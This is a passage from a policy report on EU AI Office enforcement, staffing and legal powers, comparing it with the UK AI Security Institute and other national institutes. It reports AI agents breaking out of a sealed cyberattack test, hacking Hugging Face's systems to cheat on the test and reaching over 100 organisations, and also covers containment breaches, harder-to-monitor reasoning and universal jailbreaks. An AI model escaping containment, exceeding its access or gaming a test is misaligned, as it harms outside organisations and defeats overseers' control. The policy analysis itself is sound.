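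National authorities still supervise some AI systems even when one company makes both the system and its underlying model. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI that runs critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. The exceptions leave sector regulators in charge of the fields they know best, as defenders of existing regulators recommend.

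The Office gained powers over the products it supervises that the Act does not give it over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and seal rooms and files during an inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €5 million a day.

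Articles 91 to 93 contain no power to enter premises to investigate a model. This may matter less than it seems, because an inspection of a chatbot could easily turn up evidence about the underlying model, and the Omnibus allows officials to use what they find for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole. A bigger limit is that the power of entry covers only premises in the EU, and most leading companies train their models elsewhere.

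The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that many countries had not yet set up their authorities. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. Until the end of 2027, the Office's new responsibility for products will therefore mostly concern the Act's bans and transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine.

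The delay has little direct effect on long-term risk, and it gives the Office time to hire before the high-risk rules take effect. The Office, which is small, will then have to check chatbots that screen job applicants as well as models that might escape human control. Complaints about the chatbots could easily take priority, because they will come from identifiable people with lawyers.

### Staff and money

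The Office started without new money. The founding decision required DG CONNECT to find officials among its existing staff and to pay for outside recruits from the EU's digital funding programme. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked how this would work, according to Euronews (2024). The Commission replied that the EU's 2021 to 2027 budget had no additional funds for the Office. It expected the Office to need about 100 people, 80 recruited from elsewhere and 20 transferred within the Commission.

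The Commission later raised the target to more than 140 staff, and the Office took about two years to reach it. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández reports the number that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave in reply to a parliamentary question.

| Date | Whole Office | Safety unit |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | About 100 planned | – |
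| May 2024 | More than 140 planned | – |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | – |
| About June 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 |
| July 2026 | – | 36 |
| September 2026 | – | About 40 |

The figures for the safety unit differ slightly, but not enough to matter much. Some may include trainees, people on leave or officials on loan from national governments.

At the start of August 2026, Politis reported that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had a combined 71 people, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts across the two during 2027. ABC News described 38 additional people who would "begin monitoring AI companies". These are probably the same posts, and Politis's later date seems more likely because the Commission was still advertising them.

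Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The safety unit had about 40 in 2026 and would have to grow by around 41% a year to reach that number. Even if all 40 new posts went to the unit, it would have only half the recommended staff. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech website, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts signed an open letter calling for 160. For comparison, Virkkunen promised 200 staff for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, according to European Business Review.

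Whether 160 is the right number depends on what the Office tries to do. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the systemic-risk threshold by June 2025, so a unit of 36 would have about one person for each model. That may be enough to read the companies' reports, but it isn't enough to repeat their tests. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three organisations and several researchers and members of Parliament asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and evaluation results, which takes many more people than reading reports.

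EU staffing rules also constrain hiring. They fix salaries by grade, so the Office can't match what an AI company would offer an experienced engineer. EU institutions normally hire only citizens of member states, which has ruled out most British researchers since Brexit. Contract staff can usually stay at the Commission for at most six years, so the Office may lose people just as they become most useful. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes difficulty filling key posts, including the head of the safety unit and the lead scientific adviser. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as chief scientific adviser.

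The Office has attracted some good people despite the lower pay. According to Transformer, the safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and others joined from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. The Office recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds. The legal right to examine every leading model on the European market may make up for part of the lost salary for some engineers.

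The Omnibus requires the Office to receive "adequate resources", and its recitals call for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. Neither passage gives a number, and both leave the decision to the EU's normal budget procedure. The posts the Commission advertised that summer were contract positions. The next long-term EU budget begins in 2028, and until then most new staff will require taking resources from something else.

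### What the Office has no mandate to do

The Office meets the four tests for an oversight body more fully than any earlier EU institution. It has technical staff, a legal right of access to models and strong powers to act. Its mandate covers loss of control and other long-term risks when they count as systemic risks under the AI Act. Three gaps remain.

The AI Office has no role in defence or national security. The AI Act exempts military systems, and the decision that founded the Office leaves foreign and security policy to the EU's diplomatic service.

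The AI Office also has no emergency team. Its staff can receive incident reports and speed up a decision in urgent cases, but no rule requires anyone to be on call at night or to rehearse with cloud providers.

Long-range foresight is also missing from the Office's tasks. The founding decision requires it to monitor AI markets and technologies and to watch for unforeseen risks from general-purpose models, but not to forecast what AI might do in five or ten years or to plan for AGI. Staff have done some of this work on their own initiative. In November 2026 they gave the Advisory Forum an overview of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. They also receive the forecasts that the Code of Practice requires from its signatories. But a manager who is short of staff could drop this work without breaking any rule.

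Giving the AI Office a defence role would need the agreement of national governments, which are reluctant to give up control over defence. Adding a foresight role would be much easier, because the Commission can amend its decision establishing the Office without the approval of Parliament or the Council.

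## The first months of enforcement and the 2026 safety incidents

Twelve days before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The AI Office therefore started enforcement with a serious incident and an open legal question about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. By early December 2026 the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic two rounds of questions about such incidents but had not opened a formal case against either company.

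### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Stan reports that two models, including the company's flagship, Sol, escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software, then broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's service to cheat on the test. According to Soares (2026), this was the first reported case of an AI agent mounting a cyberattack that its developers did not expect.

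*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed that more than 700 agents had escaped its internal controls during the tests. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private collections of code. On 1 October OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems. Some of those organisations may not have been harmed, but the list of possible victims grew from one to more than 100 in ten weeks, so OpenAI probably did not know in July how far its agents had gone.

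### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Faisal reports that the company found three in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, which had left the models connected to the internet when they should have been isolated.

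OpenAI's models broke out of their environment, while Anthropic's got out because people had left a way open. A better checklist might have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but OpenAI would have needed an environment that its best hacking models could not break to prevent its own.

Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. A company that ran a million tests a year would have about 21 incidents at that rate, but the rate is a poor forecast because the three cases seem to share a cause that Anthropic can fix. Anthropic found them only because it looked for them, and a company that hasn't searched its records can't say it has had none. Faisal writes that by October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for AI, was citing more than 20 documented loss-of-control incidents at leading laboratories in 2026.

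### Who learned of the incidents, and when

An official said in a news report carried by Euronext that both companies had informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public, and that officials would see whether they needed to "follow up more formally". Some of the affected organisations learned of the incidents much later.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Before 21 July | The Commission, about OpenAI's incident |
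| 21 July | The public, about OpenAI's incident |
| 27 July | Anthropic's testing partner and the three organisations its models had entered |
| Before 30 July | The Commission, about Anthropic's incidents |
| 30 July | The public, about Anthropic's incidents |
| By 1 October | More than 100 organisations that OpenAI's agents might have reached |

In both cases the Commission depended on the company to come forward. It had no staff in the laboratories and no access to the activity logs, so it would not have known if OpenAI had kept quiet and Hugging Face had failed to identify the attacker.

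### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release. Legislators wanted laboratories to be able to experiment without filing paperwork for every prototype. On the reading most favourable to the companies, the models were undergoing tests, so the Act does not apply to anything they did. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers made this argument as soon as the Commission's questions became known. Even on that reading, Hugging Face could still sue, and prosecutors could use computer crime laws.

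The article's wording supports them. It makes no exception for tests that fail. It does make one for "testing in real world conditions", but that exception fits badly here, even though an agent loose on the internet is operating in the real world. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data, and nobody intended these models to break into Hugging Face.

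Commission officials take what Faisal describes as an "effect-based" view, in which the exemption no longer protects the company once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. This is sensible policy, since tests are usually left unregulated because they stay in the laboratory. It is harder to defend as a reading of the law, because the article exempts a type of activity and does not mention its effects. It would also make a company's duties depend on luck. If two laboratories sealed their test environments equally badly, the Act would apply only to the one whose model happened to escape.

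A simpler argument against applying the exemption is that it covers testing before release, and some of these models may already have been on the market. Stan calls Sol OpenAI's flagship, and Faisal describes only one of Anthropic's three models as unreleased. If Sol and Anthropic's other two models were on sale in the EU when the tests took place, it is hard to see how the exemption would apply to them. The companies might reply that the version under test was a different model, for example because it lacked the usual safeguards. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat everything a provider develops from the same large training run as one model.

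The Commission could also examine how the company manages risk rather than the test itself. The duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks also covers risks from developing a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

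Suppose a company tells the AI Office that it runs agents with strong hacking skills only in sealed environments, and one of them then escapes. The escape may be exempt from the Act, but it is also evidence that the company's safety framework was wrong, and the company relies on the same framework for the models it sells. The Commission could find a breach in the framework without deciding whether the Act covers the test.

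Two recitals support this approach. Recital 114 calls for measures throughout a model's lifecycle, and Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The companies' best reply is that, under Article 2(8), the whole regulation, including Article 55, does not apply before release. "Development" in Article 55 would then mean decisions made during development that cause harm after release, such as training a model on instructions for making weapons.

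The risk-management reading is the Commission's strongest against any company that already sells a systemic-risk model in Europe, as both companies do. It would fail against a laboratory that had not yet released anything. Under this reading, the Commission could punish poor risk assessment and order a better one, but it might never establish that attacking another company during a test breaks the Act.

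The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after the breaches. OpenAI could argue that a fine for something that happened in July would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it based a fine on what the companies did from August onwards, such as whether they corrected their test environments and how quickly they traced the damage. The 1 October notices to more than 100 organisations fall within that period.

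Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final ruling on the question, and that usually takes years. Legislators could instead amend the Act to say that the exemption ends when a model acts outside the test environment. But Parliament and the Council amended the Act as recently as July, mainly to make compliance easier, and may not want to reopen it.

### The AI Office's questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Each request was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, whose firm represents general-purpose model providers in the EU, thought them less simple than that. He described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative, and took the requests as a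 sign that it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

On 9 October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to the makers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin reports that the requests covered external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The panel was holding a special meeting that day on loss of control. According to the European Commission, the agenda also included self-improving AI and how far people can still monitor models.

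Five days later, at a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen said publicly that enforcement had begun. She named no companies, but Euronews reported the same day that the Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the Office had judged them insufficient. (Faisal gives 14 October as the date of the requests to the two companies, but that is the date of the speech, and the requests may have gone out earlier.)

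The Commission asked more questions in November. Uuk summarises a report in the Brussels publication Rapporteur, in which a Commission spokesperson says they concerned the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Scientific Panel contributed some of the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, well beyond the two famous cases.

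Both companies replied. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Nemko, a testing and certification company, points out about the earlier requests that a request for information is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

About four and a half months (138 days) passed between OpenAI's disclosure and 6 December. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, it grew by a factor of about 2.4 while the Commission was still gathering facts. The Office has been quick by the standards of EU law, and a rushed case that collapsed in court would do lasting damage to a new regulator. The delay came mostly from having to ask the companies for information. In November officials were still trying to learn how many incidents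 there had been. People with access to the companies' logs could probably have found out in days.

### The Commission's defence of the Act

The Commission maintains that it needs no new law. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen considered the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) explains the Commission's reasoning that the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks and lets the Commission impose massive fines or even bans. Fortune (2026) quotes a Commission statement, issued the day after Anthropic's disclosure, that lists loss of control among the systemic risks the rules cover.

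This is a fair description of the law for models on sale in Europe. It is less convincing for the weeks or months before release, when both companies were running dangerous tests and the Commission's authority is disputed. A ban on sales in Europe would also have done little to help Hugging Face, because the agents escaped from a test. The Commission assumes, too, that companies assess their risks honestly and well. The proposals that followed the incidents mostly try to make the Commission less dependent on that assumption.

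### EU teams inside the laboratories

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI laboratories. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants, where they can walk into the control room instead of waiting for a report.

An embedded team would fill the gap that became apparent in July. It could read the logs on the day of an incident and might notice beforehand that a test environment had a connection it shouldn't have. It would also see how a company uses its models internally, which outsiders mostly learn about from the company.

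The AI Office could not easily staff such teams. Four people at each of five companies would make 20, more than half of the 36 people in its safety unit in July. It also could not force companies to accept them, because most of the laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials have no authority, and even within the EU the Office has no power to enter premises to investigate a model. Some companies might agree, however. Anthropic has committed itself to hosting outside evaluators, and a company facing a formal investigation could offer to host an EU team as one of the commitments that the Commission can make binding. Inspectors who spend years in one company's offices may come to share its views, so the Office would need to rotate them.

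Martino Lena objects that access alone doesn't show an inspector what to look for. She cites OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model for dangerous abilities. The model sometimes refused a task, which could mean it was either unable or unwilling to do it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, so it risked overrating the model's abilities rather than missing one. The choice is defensible, as she says, but another company could choose differently, and their results would not be comparable. The document that describes this choice also reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment (roughly, its disposition to behave as intended) as the main safeguard.

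She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle at which a company has to make such judgements. Companies would state what they decided at each point and why. The Office could see when one company's answers differed from the others', but it would not dictate the answers. The Office could introduce this when it next revises the Code of Practice. The approach needs far fewer people than embedded teams, but it would not catch a company that gave false answers.

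### Checking what companies report

In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA demanded that the EU be able to check companies' declarations for itself, in order to catch false answers. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on these declarations. Uuk reports that two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them.

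In the autumn, the Commission asked how many times models had escaped, and OpenAI and Anthropic answered. With secure computers and engineers of their own, officials could also ask for a sample of the logs, look for escapes the company had missed, and repeat some of the tests. They would need to check only occasionally, as tax inspectors do, because a company that may be checked has a reason to be careful every time. Unlike embedded teams, these checks could start under the Office's existing powers to demand documents and evaluate models, though the dispute over Article 2(8) might limit what it could demand about unreleased models.

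The signatories also want the Commission to follow up its questions with every power it has, up to fines and removal from the market. They cite what they call a seismic shift in systemic risk during 2026, and write that AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. In November, however, the Commission was still asking the companies whether and where the EU had been affected.

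### International monitoring

The AI Act gives the Commission authority over models on the EU market, but the agents could have victims anywhere. In July, a government outside the EU with no AI laboratory of its own had to rely on OpenAI's announcement, or on a private warning from someone who knew more. The international monitoring body that Finland and Norway want could collect incident reports from each member and warn the others.

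Such a body could start without the United States, though it would be much weaker. It would have no right to information from American companies, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules would limit what the AI Office could share with it. Members would probably have to begin with incidents in their own territory, which the victims could report directly.

The signatories of the open letter want the EU to back a different proposal, Canada's Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. That board monitors risks to the world's financial system and agrees standards with national regulators, but its recommendations aren't binding. If Canada's board worked the same way, it would help regulators demand the same precautions everywhere, so that a company could not avoid them by moving its tests abroad. It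 would depend on national authorities for information, so it would complement a monitoring body rather than replace one.

### The United States and the November midterms

President Trump's opposition to controls on AI is the main obstacle to either body, and his allies argue that restrictions would help China. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026) describes how Trump dropped the previous administration's AI strategy soon after returning to office and opposed regulation. But by the summer of 2026, his administration faced a deadline to set rules for AI and was dealing with safety questions that U.S. allies had worked on for years.

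The argument about China is a stronger objection to limits on AI development than to monitoring, because reporting an escaped agent does not slow development. But an international monitor would learn things about American models that the US government could reasonably want to keep from rivals. A monitor that dealt only with incidents and had no access to the models would partly address that concern.

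The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, the EU then renewed its push for a global agreement, hoping that a weakened president and a public backlash against technology companies would help. Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but expected it to take time. Virkkunen said the EU was raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the UN, and warned that incidents like the Hugging Face breach would probably recur. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) shows that EU leaders wanted to strengthen Europe's AI industry as well as contain the risks.

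The election changes less than the EU hopes, at least until the next president takes office in January 2029. The president negotiates international agreements for the United States, and Congress can't make him join one. He can also veto laws, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. But from January 2027 the Democrats will control the committees that can summon company executives and demand documents without his consent. Public hearings on the July incidents could give the AI Office information it has so far had to request from the companies.

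## The UK AI Security Institute and other national institutes

The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models when the AI Office's safety unit had 36 people. The United Kingdom built up technical expertise first. Its AI Security Institute has tested leading models since 2023, and Narayan (2026), as minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that it employs more than 100 technical specialists. But the institute can't make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

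### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Ministers modelled it on the 2020 Vaccine Taskforce, which had worked outside the usual Whitehall routines, and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first state body focused on the risks of advanced AI. *National Governance*, a textbook chapter on AI policy, quotes Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, on his worries about terrorism, cyberattacks and the unlikely case in which humanity loses control of AI completely.

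The exemptions from civil service rules on pay and hiring probably mattered as much as the funding. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe study (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), reports that the new body assembled a team of world-leading AI researchers within three months. The pay is still below what AI companies offer (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so some of these researchers took a pay cut to join.

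On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), he wanted the name to reflect a focus on serious risks to national security and on crime. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. It continued its work on loss of control, even though that risk is harder to explain to voters than fraud or terrorism.

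The government's 2025 spending review gave the institute another £240 million. If spent over the review's three years, that is £80 million a year, the figure that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, used in a speech on 5 December 2026. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she compared it with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion a year. The institute therefore gets £1 for every £25,000 spent on AI worldwide. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem, because most of the £2 trillion is unrelated to the few models that need testing.

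The institute also has a "strategic awareness" team. According to Negele and colleagues, the team studies the main uncertainties about where AI is heading, tracks indicators and warning signs, and briefs senior decision-makers. The AI Office's tasks do not include this kind of long-range foresight.

### How the institute tests a model

A company that cooperates gives the AI Security Institute access to a model before release, under an agreement that protects the company's secrets. Staff test whether the model could break into a computer network, escape human control or help a novice make a biological weapon. They also try to get past its safeguards. They report their findings to the company, which decides what to fix. The institute doesn't certify models as safe. It also briefs British and allied policymakers, and has put more than £15 million into grants for outside research.

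Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. The number of flaws doesn't show how serious they were, and the details are often secret because a full description would help people exploit them. The institute's software is easier to judge. Inspect, its free program for running evaluations, lets testers give different models the same tasks and score the answers in the same way. Several other national institutes use it, as do independent evaluators in the United States and elsewhere. Sharing software makes it much easier for governments to compare results.

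In December 2025 the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which pools two years of tests on more than 30 models. Models completed about 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and about 50% in 2025. In 2025 the testers also found the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which normally require a person to have more than ten years' experience. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months.

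Other tests measured skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power. The success rate in these simulations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The testers also found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful requests, for every system they examined. But safeguards improved, and finding one took them about 40 times as long for the newer of two models released six months apart.

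Computer Weekly quotes Narayan as saying that the institute lets the government understand AI systems as they evolve, "not after the fact". The trends report does this only in part. Its averages depend on which tasks the testers chose, and its results were already a few months old when it was published. The testers also judged that models would probably fail to copy themselves in real-world conditions. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents sustained an attack on Hugging Face by moving their infrastructure from one online service to another. They were using several of the same skills outside a laboratory, though they were not copying themselves in the sense that the institute had tested.

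### Seventeen days without new models

At the Bletchley summit, companies agreed to have their models tested before release, but they can stop at any time. Doubts about that promise arose within months. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that a parliamentary committee was concerned by claims that the institute had been unable to test some models in time.

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The office wanted American systems to be secure before partners saw the models. Anthropic had already limited its Mythos 5.1 model to a group of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was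 the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

By 11 October the White House had changed its mind, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports. The next day the British government announced that evaluations of the latest models were under way. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the first press report of the request to the news of the reversal, so the real gap was probably longer. An interruption of 17 days hardly matters for a study of yearly trends, but it can take up most of the time available for testing a model before release.

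A British law might not have prevented this. Anthropic would have had to choose between a British legal duty and a request from its own government, which had other ways to apply pressure. Stan notes that earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models. The institute therefore needs the goodwill of both the US government and the companies.

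A law would make more difference in an ordinary disagreement with a company. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies disclose incidents. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts when the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company thinks it is safe.

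### Proposals for a law

The government told a committee of the UK Parliament that its approach was to build expertise in the public sector first and then regulate quickly where things go wrong. It had earlier promised, in reply to a committee that reported in 2024, to consult soon on binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models and to give the institute a statutory basis (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). By early December 2026 it had done neither.

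The nearest thing to a power over AI companies is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government tabled on 19 October 2026. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) explains that if an electricity company or a data centre uses a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it is based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests and impose sanctions if it refuses.

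Smith opposes the clause and complains that Parliament had almost no time to examine it, so she had reason to stress how far it could reach. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a milder purpose, learning how AI security incidents occur and stopping them from recurring. It adds that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would have to follow. Even on Smith's reading, the power applies only if an essential service uses the model, so it would be poorly suited to examining a model that nobody outside the company has used yet.

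Ministers are also considering how companies should report near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). That would go further than the AI Act, whose definition of a serious incident excludes near misses. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The AI Office has no emergency team, so Britain is slightly ahead of the EU on emergency response, though in October it was still planning.

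In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to examine models or stop their release, and weak controls on how companies use models internally. On 5 December Metreweli called for independent testing before release to become a normal requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring such testing. According to Business Quarter, he reasoned that the leading developers are in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to their technology if it acted alone.

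Smith cites research on this risk from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The UK had no AI law, so most of the EU's delays probably have causes other than the AI Act. If the two markets were otherwise alike, EU rules of every kind would account for delaying or withholding about 4% of releases. That is a real drawback, but a small one for a market the size of the EU. The UK has about 3% of the world economy, so a company could more easily decide that releasing a model there isn't worth the trouble.

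Reynolds's argument is weaker when he treats testing as a way of slowing AI down. A company that already gives the institute a model before release would lose little if the law required it to. But others in the government are also cautious. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. For now, the government prefers an international agreement, which it hopes to negotiate while it chairs the G20 in 2027.

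Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest the institute should depend less on early access. It could help build a British industry of private AI testers, for example by setting the requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure. This would be useful, but plenty of organisations can advise testing firms, and no other British body can examine leading models before their public release.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

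The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, in the same week as Britain. In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. As in Britain, the agreements were voluntary.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute had also dropped "safety" from its name, but the American institute's mission changed more. The center was to help American companies innovate, assess rival systems from abroad and oppose foreign rules that it considered burdensome. It kept its tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In one of its first big evaluations under the new name, it found that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models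 to follow malicious instructions. The finding is useful, but the center is not an ideal judge of foreign models because its job includes promoting American AI.

The center still has no basis in statute, so a future commerce secretary could rename it again or close it. The center also did not make the request that cut Britain off in September. The White House has been using its influence over the companies directly. The Straits Times reports that President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents.

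Congress could create more durable powers. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal evaluation programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day. The Department of Energy would run the programme, so the center would gain no power from it. More recent proposals would let the government order an emergency shutdown. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary of November 2026, objects that these proposals don't define what evidence would justify a shutdown. The center's testers would be well placed to supply that evidence, but only if somebody has the right to call on them and they have had access to the model.

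None of these proposals had become law by late November. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters will have to start again under the new Democratic majority.

### France and Germany

France is the only EU member state with an institute of this kind. In early 2025 it announced the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence (INESIA). INESIA is a consortium of four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government unit that analyses online platforms. The prime minister's national security secretariat and the economy ministry jointly supervise it.

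This was quick and cheap, and it gave France an explicit mandate to work on national security, which the AI Office lacks. Negele and colleagues also report criticisms that INESIA has a less secure budget and less operational freedom than the British institute, and that its members may withhold information or compete with one another. An engineer at Inria who finds a dangerous capability is still employed by Inria, not INESIA. That may not matter for occasional joint evaluations, but in an emergency it could be unclear who was in charge.

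Germany, the largest EU country, had no institute in late 2025 and appears not to have founded one since. It had officials working on AI in the chancellery, at least five ministries and the federal cybersecurity agency, but no single team responsible for understanding the most advanced models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Germany, nine other countries and the EU agreed to work together on the science of AI safety, but Germany did not join the network of institutes that grew out of that agreement. Negele and colleagues write that Germany has made no concerted effort to hire leading AI researchers, and that many of the best qualified Germans work in Silicon Valley or for other countries' institutes.

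The AI Office already examines these models on behalf of all 27 EU countries. Germany could reasonably rely on it for safety on the EU market, but not for defence and intelligence, which the treaties leave to national governments.

### Money, pay and legal power

The British institute and the AI Office are almost mirror images of each other.

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
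| Starting budget | £100 million (about €113 million) | €46 million |
| Specialists | More than 100 | About 40 in the safety unit |
| Pay and hiring | Wide exemptions from civil service rules | Standard EU grades and procedures |
| Access to models | By agreement with each company | By law, for models on the EU market |
| If a company refuses | No penalty | Fines or limits on sale |
| National security | Part of its remit | Outside its remit |

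The AI Office began with about 41% as much funding as the British institute, or about €0.10 for each of the EU's 450 million residents compared with €1.64 for each of the UK's 69 million. Testing a model costs the same however many people use it, so population isn't the best basis for comparison. But the AI Office also has to read companies' reports, investigate breaches and defend its decisions in court, which the British institute does not.

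The difference in staff remains when the wider organisations are counted. Negele and colleagues estimate that at least 300 people in the institute and its parent department worked on AI policy and on following the technology in late 2025. The estimate relies on an unnamed government source and includes people who don't test models. The whole AI Office, including its research and innovation units, had about half as many staff by mid-2026.

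The security remit affects the quality of the tests, because a tester may need to know facts that governments keep secret to judge whether a model reveals something that would help to build a weapon. The British institute can ask colleagues in the intelligence agencies for these facts, while the AI Office depends on a member state being willing to share them.

### Expertise without power

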